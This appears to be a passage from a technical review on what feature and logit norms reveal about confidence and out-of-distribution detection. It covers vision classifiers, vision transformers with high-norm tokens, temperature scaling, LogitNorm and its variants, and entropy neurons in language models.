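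*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) found a much smaller benefit from scaling features to length 1. Across 12 vision transformers, scaling lowered the average error only from 37.2% to 36.0%, and it raised the error of two ViT models by about 3 points each. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of models, since the 12 included no SwinV2 models, one of the families that gained most in the larger test.

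They propose dividing each vector by its norm raised to a power β. With β = 0 the vector is unchanged, and with β = 1 it has length 1. With β = 0.5, norms of 25 and 100 become 5 and 10, so some of the difference remains. The best β varied widely between models and between collections of unfamiliar pictures, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in norm. Their method chooses β from familiar pictures alone. It uses a summary of how many directions the vectors vary in locally and how quickly the variation within classes decreases from one direction to the next. The method brought the average error to 35.3%, a small gain over plain scaling, but the result suggests that the norm carries useful information in some models and mostly noise in others.

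### Density estimates can reject the clearest pictures

A normalizing flow estimates density much as RepVLM does for CLIP embeddings, but it learns a mapping between training vectors and a Gaussian distribution. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) trains such flows on the feature vectors of existing classifiers and rejects images whose features have low estimated density.

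Very long vectors are rare, so a flow trained on raw vectors can give them a low density. Cook and colleagues give the example of a perfect picture of a cat that the detector rejects as unfamiliar because its norm is unusually high. The Mahalanobis detector typically makes the opposite mistake of accepting an unfamiliar picture with a short vector. Scaling the vectors to length 1 before training the flow removes the problem. The table gives AUROC for ImageNet classifiers, with the top softmax probability for comparison.

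| Network and unfamiliar pictures | Flow, raw vectors | Flow, scaled vectors | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, textures | 0.870 | 0.982 | 0.805 |
| ResNet-50, plants and animals | 0.498 | 0.818 | 0.884 |
| ResNet-50, places | 0.589 | 0.725 | 0.805 |
| Swin-T, textures | 0.879 | 0.929 | 0.817 |
| Swin-T, plants and animals | 0.893 | 0.922 | 0.899 |
| Swin-T, places | 0.796 | 0.770 | 0.803 |

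Scaling helped the ResNet-50 a lot, but the results for Swin-T, a small transformer, are mixed. Even with scaling, the flow often did worse than the top probability on anything except textures.

Cook and colleagues also found that, in a CIFAR-10 classifier, pictures with longer original vectors got higher densities from the flow trained on scaled vectors, and that the classifier labelled high-density pictures correctly more often. The flow was trained without the norms, so long vectors in this classifier must have pointed in common directions. The earlier comparisons with CLIP and SigLIP found no such consistent link, so the link probably depends on the model.

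### Inputs far from the training data

An input very unlike the training data can produce a very large norm and near-certain probabilities. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, convolutions, pooling and similar layers.

Take any input x and multiply it by a growing factor α, so that it moves along a ray away from the origin. The proof has three steps:

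1. **The on/off pattern eventually stops changing.** Each pattern of active and inactive ReLU units corresponds to one region of input space. The regions are convex, so the ray crosses each of them in a single stretch. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must enter a last one and stay there.
2. **In that region the network is linear, plus a constant.** The logit of class k is α × (v_k · x) + c_k, where v_k and c_k are fixed for the region.
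3. **The gaps between logits grow with α.** If v_k · x is largest for one class, that class's lead over every other class grows without limit, and softmax gives it a probability that approaches 1.

Suppose the dog logit in the last region is 0.3α − 2 and the cat logit is 0.1α. The probability of "dog" is then 0.5 at α = 10, 0.88 at α = 20 and 0.9997 at α = 50, even though the input looks less and less like a picture as α grows.

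The theorem requires that no two classes have the same v_k in a region, and ordinary training would almost never produce such a match. It then holds for almost every direction, because two classes tie exactly for the lead in only a vanishingly small set of directions. Dividing the logits by a constant temperature doesn't help, since the gaps between them still grow without limit.

The result also applies to the feature norm. The last layer computes the logits from the feature vector with fixed weights, so the logits can't grow without limit unless the norm of the feature vector does too. Neither a threshold on the top probability nor a minimum norm would reject such an input.

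Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. It matters more for inputs without such limits, such as sensor readings, and for software errors, such as failing to convert pixel values from the 0–255 scale to the 0–1 scale, which makes every input 255 times larger. Within the normal range, noise images in *Mahalanobis++* mostly had short vectors instead. The theorem also doesn't cover vision transformers, because their layer normalisation divides each vector by its own scale.

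Radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored training examples, avoid this problem. Hein and colleagues prove that these networks give all classes nearly equal probabilities when an input is far from the training data. For ordinary networks, they propose making half of each training batch noise images. For each noise image, they search nearby for the version with the highest top-class probability, then train the network to lower that probability. Without the search, networks trained on noise still gave high probabilities to inputs close to the noise images. The method greatly reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated image collections, while test error on the original task stayed similar.

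### Blank patches with the longest vectors

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and represents each one as a vector, called a token. It usually adds a class token, which collects information about the whole picture. Each patch token has a norm, but a map of these norms may not show where the network detects something clearly.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that the patch tokens with the largest norms often lie on uniform background. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150, roughly ten times those of the other tokens. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. The image patches at these positions closely resembled their neighbours, so they carried little information of their own.

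Darcet and colleagues then tested what the long tokens contain. A simple classifier could identify a normal token's position in the picture 42% of the time, but a long token's only 23% of the time. Long tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. However, a classifier given a single token named the aircraft model correctly 79% of the time from a long token and 17% from a normal one. They propose that the network discards the contents of redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole picture.

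If a few tokens are ten times as long as the rest, they can dominate any norm computed over all patches. If 2.37% of tokens were this long, they would supply about 71% of the sum of squared norms. The overall norm would then largely measure how many background patches the network had reused.

Darcet and colleagues removed the outliers from the patches by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, which don't correspond to any part of the picture and are discarded at the end. Registers improved a method that finds objects without labels from 35.3% to 55.4% on one benchmark when it used DINOv2, but made it slightly worse when it used OpenCLIP. *ViT-5* (2026), a transformer design, includes four registers by default.

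This repair requires retraining the model. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) avoided this after tracing the outliers to a small set of neurons. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, outliers emerged after the feed-forward part of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons had consistently high activations at the outlier positions. Copying these neurons' highest activation to another patch and setting them to zero elsewhere moved the outliers to that patch.

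Moving the activations to one added token outside the image removed the outliers from the patches without changing ImageNet accuracy. Switching the neurons off instead lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs the long vectors somewhere. This is strong evidence that a few neurons can make a patch token long for reasons unrelated to how clear the patch is.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the tests on more models. They trained classifiers to label ImageNet pictures from a single token and compared ordinary tokens with the longest 2%:

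| Model | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin-S | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The small DINOv2 has no real outliers, which explains its small gap. Model size alone doesn't determine the norms, because the base version of OpenCLIP had larger norms than a much bigger version. Swin and PVT, which process an image at several resolutions, were also exceptions. In Swin, high-norm tokens clustered on meaningful parts of the image, and in PVT they were worse than ordinary tokens for identifying the object. Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the underlying cause of the high norms an open question.

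Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high-norm tokens are a symptom of a shortcut. Transformers trained only on whole-image labels, they argue, spread information about the object into the plentiful background patches. The patch most similar to the class token lay inside the object's bounding box in 68.4% of images for a ResNet and 42.7% for a vision transformer. Adding registers removed the high norms, but the figure was still only 41.5%. DINO, an earlier model without high-norm tokens, scored 45.3%. A normal-looking norm map therefore does not guarantee that the network's summary of the image is based on the object.

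### Class frequency and long training

Norms can differ between classes for reasons unrelated to any single picture. Frequent classes can get longer or shorter vectors than rare ones, probably depending on the training loss. The differences may also have other causes. SwinV2-B's average norm varied strongly between ImageNet classes, which have roughly equal numbers of pictures, although the model's pretraining on a larger and less balanced collection may have contributed.

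Differences in typical norm between classes can do harm even when the norm works well overall. Suppose lynx make up 4% of a wildlife camera's pictures and have shorter feature vectors than deer. A threshold that accepts 95% of all familiar pictures could reject every lynx. Comparing each picture's norm with the usual norms for its predicted class would reduce this problem, but this requires enough pictures of the rare class, and the prediction may be wrong.

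Long training can even out feature norms. When a classifier keeps training after it labels nearly all its training images correctly, the feature vectors of each class tend to gather around one point, and the class averages end up equally far from the overall average. This is called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, all the training images in a class would have the same feature norm, so the norm couldn't identify the blurred or mislabelled ones. Norms would also be similar across classes if the overall average lay near the origin.

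In Zhang and Xiang's comparison, the norm detected unfamiliar pictures best in the networks with the most compact classes. So as a network approaches neural collapse, its norms can become better at detecting new kinds of object while losing information about the quality of its training pictures. The wide, uneven norms in *Mahalanobis++* suggest that many pretrained ImageNet models are far from neural collapse.

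### What to check in a new model

The first thing to check is which vector the norm comes from. Layer normalisation may have removed the information the norm carried, and a patch token's norm means something different from the norm of a whole-image vector. For a transformer, a map of patch norms over a few dozen images will show whether high-norm tokens sit on blank background. If they do, a score that pools patch norms needs registers or the test-time repair first.

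The next step is to test the norm on labelled pictures from the intended task. A test of how well it catches mistakes should compare the norms of pictures the network labels correctly and incorrectly. A test of how well it detects new kinds of object should use natural photographs as well as noise, and none of them should show known classes. The top softmax probability takes no extra computation, so the norm should beat it or add to it. The tests should also report results by class, and by image quality if the norm is meant to rank good pictures, because the most useful face photos can have smaller norms than middling ones.

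A detector based on distance or density needs another test, which requires no unfamiliar pictures. The test is to score some feature vectors multiplied by 0.5 and by 2, along with a vector of zeros. If the detector rates the halved vectors or the zero vector as more familiar than real pictures, it should be compared with and without scaling the vectors to length 1. Scaling doesn't help every model, so the raw vectors are preferable if they do better on the test pictures.

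A very large norm can come from a scaling error in the input, so it helps to check the range of the input values before they reach the network. Rejecting inputs with unusually large norms would catch some of these errors, but may also discard some of the clearest images. All the norm tests need repeating after any fine-tuning, as the augreg models show.

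## Why do large logits cause overconfidence, and what does normalizing them do?

Softmax turns large logits into probabilities close to 1, and ordinary training keeps enlarging the logits long after a network labels its training images correctly. The probabilities then overstate how often the network is right. Dividing the logits by their norm counters this. Including this division in the training loss makes many unfamiliar images easier to detect. Applying it to an already trained classifier can help identify its mistakes, though about a third of pretrained ImageNet models gain nothing from it.

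### One temperature for every picture

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a five-layer network design from 1998 with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The old network had a calibration error of 4.9%. The ResNet was more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.5%, and its probabilities were too high on average. Calibration also got worse with more depth or width, with batch normalisation, and with less weight decay. Guo and colleagues don't claim that any of these causes the poor calibration.

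One of their training runs shows that accuracy can improve while calibration worsens. Late in training, the ResNet's error on test pictures fell from 29% to 27%, but its cross-entropy on the same pictures rose. Enlarging the logits still lowers the loss on training pictures that the network already gets right, but it raises the loss on test pictures that the network gets wrong.

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, T. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled images the network didn't train on. If the dog logit is 9 and the cat logit is 1, the probability of "dog" is 0.9997 at T = 1, 0.98 at T = 2 and 0.88 at T = 4. The table shows how much this reduced calibration error in Guo and colleagues' tests.

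| Data and network | Before | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5-layer LeNet | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer ResNet | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer ResNet | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet, 152-layer ResNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |

More flexible corrections did no better. When each class had its own factor, the learned factors were nearly the same. A full matrix of weights overfitted and raised the CIFAR-100 ResNet's calibration error to 25.5%. One shared factor corrects most of the miscalibration, so most of it probably comes from the overall size of the logits and not from particular classes.

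Temperature scaling also leaves every predicted class unchanged. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that no other linear correction of the logits has this property. They also show that T has a single best value if the classifier misclassifies at least one held-out picture. If it gets them all right, the best T is zero, which pushes every top probability to 1. Fitting T on a small held-out set could therefore make an overconfident network worse. One safeguard is to forbid any T below 1.

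The weakness of temperature scaling is that it uses the same T for every image. If a network gives an unfamiliar object logits as large as those it gives a clear photo of a dog, temperature scaling shrinks both by the same factor.

### Taking the norm out of the loss

LogitNorm, the method that Wei and colleagues proposed, uses a different temperature for each picture, and does so during training. If n is the norm of the picture's logits z, the loss is

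loss = −ln( e^(z_y / (τ × n)) / Σ e^(z_j / (τ × n)) )

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, the sum runs over all classes, and τ is a constant that engineers choose. Inside this loss every logit vector has length 1/τ, so the network can't lower the loss by making the logits larger. It has to change their direction. L2-softmax for faces works in much the same way, except that it fixes the length of the feature vector one step earlier.

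The constant τ has to be small. After division by n, each logit lies between −1 and 1, so the correct class can lead a rival by at most 2/τ. For k classes, this gives a lower bound on the loss:

loss ≥ ln(1 + (k − 1) × e^(−2/τ))

A network can't reach this bound, because a vector of length 1 can't have one entry of 1 and nine of −1. With ten classes, the best possible vector has one entry of about 0.95 and nine of about −0.11, so the correct class leads the others by 1.05/τ. The table gives the bound, the lowest loss a network can reach, and the probability of the correct class at that loss.

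| τ | Lower bound on the loss | Lowest reachable loss | Highest probability in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.42 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

At τ = 1, even a perfect network would have a large loss on every picture, which makes training difficult. Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which fixes the logit vector's length at 25. They chose this value by testing on random noise, so they needed no real unfamiliar pictures.

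The method made top softmax probability much better at detecting unfamiliar pictures. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the share of unfamiliar pictures wrongly accepted fell from 49.5% to 15.7%, averaged over six datasets. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 79.8% to 58.5%. Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed.

Part of this gain was available without retraining. With the Energy score, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network wrongly accepted only 26.8% of unfamiliar pictures. The improvement also depends on the type of unfamiliar picture. With the CIFAR-100 network, the error fell from 79% to 46% on house numbers, but only from 81% to 80% on photographs of places.

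The calibration results need more care:

| Training data | Temperature fitted afterwards? | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 3.2% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 0.66% | 0.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 11.7% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 2.2% | 1.7% |

Without a fitted temperature, LogitNorm replaces overconfidence with extreme underconfidence. The CIFAR-10 network was right about 95% of the time but had a calibration error of 67%, so its average top probability was only about 28%. This happens because Wei and colleagues normalize the logits only in training, then apply softmax at test time to the raw logits, which are very small. Fitting a temperature fixes this, and LogitNorm is then slightly better calibrated than cross-entropy. Temperature scaling alone gives most of the benefit to anyone who wants only good probabilities.

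### The norm comes back at test time

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that norms carry a useful signal. If familiar pictures get longer vectors, a loss that ignores length should discard that information and make detection worse.

LogitNorm avoids the conflict by removing the norm from the loss but keeping it in the score. At test time, softmax still receives the raw logits, and their norms vary more than before. The table shows average logit norms for the CIFAR-10 network, with house numbers as the unfamiliar pictures. The last column shows the average error over all six collections. The logit penalty adds a term to ordinary cross-entropy that penalizes large norms.

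| Training loss | Norm, familiar | Norm, unfamiliar | Unfamiliar pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.5% |
| Cross-entropy with logit penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.7% |

The average logit vector for familiar pictures is only 17% longer than for pictures of house numbers when the network is trained with cross-entropy, but three times as long when it is trained with LogitNorm.

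With ten classes, softmax can give a top probability above 0.999 to logit vectors of length 10.91 and 12.80. Both kinds of picture can therefore reach probabilities close to 1, and the difference in length barely changes the highest possible value. At a length of 1.48 that value is 0.35, and at 0.49 it is 0.16. The top probability of a LogitNorm network therefore partly reflects the norm.

Cross-entropy encourages logits to grow, which pushes both familiar and unfamiliar pictures into the flat part of softmax. Normalizing the logits removes this growth. The network can still give pictures logits with different norms, because the normalized loss doesn't depend on the norm. Something else must then determine the norm, and a likely candidate is the number of learned patterns in the picture. The logit penalty instead pushes every norm down, and the gap in norm between familiar and unfamiliar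 pictures nearly vanishes.

This agrees with the earlier results on feature norms, which were better detectors in networks with a cosine classifier than in networks that used the norm to make predictions. However, the table gives only averages for one network and one kind of unfamiliar picture, so it doesn't show how well the logit norm separates individual familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. LogitNorm may also improve the directions of the logits. To compare the contributions of norm and direction, researchers could score the same pictures once by logit norm alone and once by the top probability of the normalized logits.

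### Extended Logit Normalization

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, argue that LogitNorm causes dimensional collapse, in which features vary mainly along a few directions and hardly at all along many others. They observed this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The collapse could reduce accuracy and hurt detectors that use the whole feature vector.

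They also object that the feature vectors of unfamiliar pictures crowd around the origin. This happens with ordinary cross-entropy too, but they argue that LogitNorm encourages it, because the logit norm is roughly proportional to the feature norm, which is the distance from the origin. The crowding matters for detectors that need other information. For example, combining LogitNorm with ReAct made detection much worse. It is not obviously a problem by itself, since short vectors let the top probability flag unfamiliar pictures.

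Their repair, called ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance to the decision boundaries. The boundary between two classes consists of all the feature vectors for which the two logits are equal. A feature vector's distance from it is the gap between the logits divided by the distance between the two class weight vectors. If "top" is the predicted class, the new divisor is

D = average over the other classes j of (z_top − z_j) / ‖w_top − w_j‖

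and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the logits divided by D. There is no τ to choose. Suppose there are three classes with logits 6, 2 and 0, and every two weight vectors are 2 apart. The distances to the two boundaries are 2 and 3, so D is 2.5. The scaled logits are 2.4, 0.8 and 0, and the top class gets a probability of 0.77.

As the formula stands, and leaving biases aside, ELogitNorm's loss still doesn't depend on the feature norm. Doubling the feature vector doubles both the logits and D, so the loss stays the same, as it does with LogitNorm.

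The geometric argument for it is also weak. Ding and colleagues point out that, with 512 features and ten classes, D is zero on a region of 503 dimensions, whereas the feature norm is zero only at a single point. They argue that this keeps features from collapsing to that point. But LogitNorm divides by the logit norm, which, ignoring biases, is zero on a region of at least 502 dimensions, because any feature vector perpendicular to all the class weight vectors gives zero logits. So the contrast arises almost entirely from comparing D with the feature norm instead of the logit norm.

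The experiments are better evidence. The table gives AUROC for the top softmax probability. "Similar" datasets resemble the training data, as CIFAR-100 does for a CIFAR-10 network, and "dissimilar" datasets include handwritten digits and textures.

| Training data | Unfamiliar pictures | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | similar | 0.880 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 | dissimilar | 0.907 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
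| CIFAR-100 | similar | 0.803 | 0.785 | 0.797 |
| CIFAR-100 | dissimilar | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.845 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | similar | 0.833 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | dissimilar | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.936 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | similar | 0.760 | 0.746 | 0.769 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | dissimilar | 0.852 | 0.915 | 0.932 |

ELogitNorm beat or matched LogitNorm in every row. Both methods help mostly with dissimilar pictures. On similar ones, LogitNorm did worse than plain cross-entropy everywhere except on CIFAR-10, and ELogitNorm made up most of the difference. We would expect this if the gain comes from the norm, because a new kind of animal shares many learned patterns with the known ones, while a handwritten digit shares few.

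ELogitNorm's clearest advantage is that it works with many detectors. Ding and colleagues tested six detectors on CIFAR-10, using unfamiliar images that were unlike the training data. The share of these images wrongly accepted ranged from 24% to 67% after ordinary training, but from 13% to 15% after training with ELogitNorm. ELogitNorm also avoided most of the accuracy loss seen with LogitNorm. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 77.5% with cross-entropy, 76.1% with LogitNorm and 77.4% with ELogitNorm.

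On calibration, the paper's text goes further than its numbers. It describes ELogitNorm as having the lowest calibration error whatever the scaling, but the error was lowest only when the logits were divided by D at test time as well:

| Logits used at test time | Trained with cross-entropy | Trained with LogitNorm | Trained with ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 3.3% | 58.7% | 26.7% |
| Divided by τ × norm | 4.8% | 4.1% | 4.7% |
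| Divided by D | 23.3% | 52.3% | 1.8% |

An error of 1.8% without a fitted temperature is good. But Guo et al. and Wei et al. got errors below 1% on the same dataset by fitting a temperature to an ordinary network, though with different networks.

### Normalizing a finished classifier

In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) start from pretrained classifiers. Their method is the opposite of LogitNorm, keeping the norm in the loss and removing it from the score. They also have a different aim, to rank correct predictions above mistakes on images of known classes.

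Their best method subtracts the average logit from every logit, divides the result by its p-norm and takes the largest value as the score. The p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. It equals the Euclidean norm at p = 2, and a larger p gives more weight to the largest entries. The method doesn't change the predicted class, and p is the only number to choose.

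They tested it on 84 ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 labelled images to choose p and 45,000 to evaluate the result. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, rescaled so that 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 a random one. The table shows results for some of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Top probability | p-norm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
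| VGG16 | 71.6% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| MNASNet 1.0 | 73.5% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| MNASNet 1.3 | 76.5% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 81.6% | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 84.1% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6% | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| ViT-L/16, larger input | 87.1% | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The method gave a clear gain for 58 of the 84 classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL gained most. When it rejected pictures by top probability, its error rate on the rest never fell to 2%, however many it rejected. With the p-norm score, it reached 2% while accepting 55% of pictures. For VGG16 and others, the top probability was the better score, so Cattelan and Silva advise checking on held-out pictures and keeping the top probability where normalizing doesn't help. Fewer than 500 labelled pictures were enough to choose p, and the average gain was more than four times as large with a tuned p as with p = 2.

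The gains held up on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set on which a ResNet-50's accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 80.8% on the original. The model could get back to 80.8% by accepting only the 76.2% of pictures ranked highest by top probability, or the 78.7% ranked highest by the p-norm score.

Neither a classifier's accuracy nor its basic design determines whether it benefits from normalization. The two MNASNets differ mainly in size, yet only one gained. The classifiers that gained were underconfident, while those with the most extreme top probabilities mostly ranked their mistakes well already. These results disproved Cattelan and Silva's initial guess that normalization would help overconfident classifiers, which they based on the idea that a high logit norm shows where a network has overfitted and is likely to be wrong. Many of the 84 classifiers are underconfident, although Mattei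 and Loureiro describe modern classifiers as often overconfident.

### Why a long logit vector can mark a mistake

With 1,000 classes, the top probability can be low for two reasons. One class may be a serious rival, or hundreds of irrelevant classes may each receive a little probability. Only the first suggests that the answer is wrong. Suppose a classifier produces these logits for two pictures:

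| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Top logit | 8 | 8 |
| Second logit | 2 | 6.5 |
| The other 998 logits | 0 | −2 |
| Top probability | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Top probability at T = 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.95 |
| p-norm score, p = 5 | 0.9998 | 0.93 |

Picture B's prediction is the doubtful one, but its top probability is higher because the 998 irrelevant classes together take up a quarter of the total probability in picture A. Lowering the temperature makes those classes negligible and corrects the order. The p-norm score also corrects it, because small logits add almost nothing to the norm once they are raised to the fifth power. After subtracting the average, picture B's logit vector has a Euclidean norm of about 13 and picture A's about 8, so in this example the picture with the larger norm is more likely to be misclassified.

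*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) traces the underconfidence to label smoothing, a common training technique that replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly smaller number and shares the rest among all the classes. With a smoothing strength of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for every other class.

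Smoothing weakens the top logit by different amounts for different pictures. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, it adds a downward push of

0.1 × (probability that the prediction is right) − 0.1 / 1,000

The downward push is 0.095 for a prediction with a 95% chance of being right and 0.04 for one with a 40% chance. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence more for good predictions than for bad ones, which makes it harder to rank predictions by confidence.

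Xia and colleagues tested the effect of label smoothing by training networks that differed only in its strength, which gives stronger evidence than comparing downloaded models that differ in many ways. Stronger smoothing consistently made the networks' confidence worse at ranking wrong predictions below right ones, even when accuracy improved. To reach a 1% error rate on ImageNet, the smoothed networks had to reject almost every picture. In a smoothed ResNet-50, wrong predictions had larger top logits than right ones with the same top probability, while a network trained with plain cross-entropy showed little difference. Dividing the logits by their p-norm reversed most of the decline in ranking in the smoothed networks and hardly changed the others.

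The method of Xia and colleagues subtracts the average logit before normalizing. The top logit then equals the logarithm of the top probability minus the average logarithm of all the probabilities. If two pictures have the same top probability, the remaining probability must be spread more unevenly for the one with the larger top logit, usually with most of it on a few strong rivals, as in picture B. This explains the repair better than Xia and colleagues' own account, which is that adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the normalized score. That can't be the full explanation, because subtracting the average cancels any such constant.

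A long logit vector is therefore a warning sign only when compared with those of images that have a similar top probability. Across all images, the raw top logit tended to be larger for right answers than for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.79 for VGG16 and 0.63 for EfficientNet-V2-XL. The top probability separated right from wrong answers better, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.77.

The gains in ranking mostly didn't carry over to calibration. In Cattelan and Silva's test on ImageNet classifiers, calibration error was 13% for the raw top probability, 11% for a softmax version of the p-norm method, and 3% after ordinary temperature scaling. However, temperature scaling improved ranking only about half as much as the p-norm method did. A system that has to reject doubtful images and also report probabilities can use the p-norm score for rejection and a separately fitted temperature for the probabilities.

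## Does a large norm mean certainty inside a language model?

A large norm usually doesn't mean certainty inside a language model. The model rescales its internal vector just before it predicts the next word, so a longer vector can't sharpen the prediction as it does in an ordinary image classifier. Some language models have neurons that lower confidence by making the vector longer, and in one direct test, larger norms went with less certain predictions. The size of the vector's component along one learned direction is a better candidate for a certainty signal, but it often adds little information beyond the probabilities that the model already produces.

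### The last step before a prediction

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token in the text, it keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, which corresponds to the feature vector of an image classifier. Every layer adds its output to the hidden state. After the last layer, a normalization step rescales the hidden state, and a matrix called the unembedding turns the result into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits.

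The normalization step is usually LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the state's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned weights and constants. RMSNorm, which Llama and Qwen models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, which is the norm divided by the square root of the number of entries. With either method, doubling the state also doubles the divisor, so the logits stay the same. In an ordinary image classifier, doubling the feature vector has the same effect as halving the temperature.

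The norm still matters when only part of the state grows. Suppose the unembedding reads one part of the state and ignores another part at right angles to it. If the part it reads has length 3 and the ignored part is zero, let the top logit lead the runner-up by 5. Normalization then gives

logit gap = 5 × (length of the part read) / (total norm)

| Part read | Part ignored | Total norm | Logit gap | Probability of the top token, out of two |
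|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 6 | 4 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 0.985 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 0.953 |

Raising the ignored part from 0 to 4 increases the norm from 3 to 5 and makes the model less confident. Doubling the part that the unembedding reads then raises both the norm and the confidence. The state in the last row is twice as long as in the second row, but the probability is the same. Confidence depends on the state's direction, which determines the share of the state that the unembedding reads.

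### Neurons that lower confidence by adding length

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave the first account of neurons that work like the second row of the table. A neuron here is one unit in a layer, which adds its own fixed vector to the state, scaled by its activation. Earlier researchers had noticed that some neurons in GPT-2's last layer had unusually long vectors but barely changed the logits. This was odd because weight decay penalizes long weight vectors, so training should have shrunk any that did nothing. Gurnee and colleagues called them entropy neurons. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities, so high entropy means low confidence.

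Stolfo and colleagues found that the unembedding of GPT-2 Small almost ignores about a dozen of the state's 768 directions, and that entropy neurons write almost entirely into those. To test whether the neurons act through normalization, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated this with the normalization divisor held fixed. Across 25,600 tokens, fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons but removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) reports that the divisor accounts for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B, but only about 40% in the Pythia models.

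One neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to act as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly expected "otherapy" to follow "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss. Stolfo and colleagues also gave the model the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row, which makes the second copy easy to predict. Capping the neuron's activation at its average during the second copy cut the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%.

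This neuron is therefore most active when the model is already very confident, and it makes the model less confident. Comparing norms with probabilities alone could show that large norms go with high confidence, even though increasing the norm in this way lowers confidence. Correlations between norm and confidence therefore need to be paired with an intervention.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by removing normalization from GPT-2. They replaced each varying divisor with a fixed number, one layer at a time, and trained the model a little more after each replacement. Once normalization was removed, disabling the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium no longer changed the loss. The model also became more confident, with average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose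 from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first calibration figure as 0.0019, but gives its interval as 0.018 to 0.020.)

This is good evidence that the neurons need the varying divisor. It is weaker evidence that losing them caused the overconfidence, and Baroni and colleagues suspect that other causes contributed. Extra training with normalization left in place also weakened the neurons.

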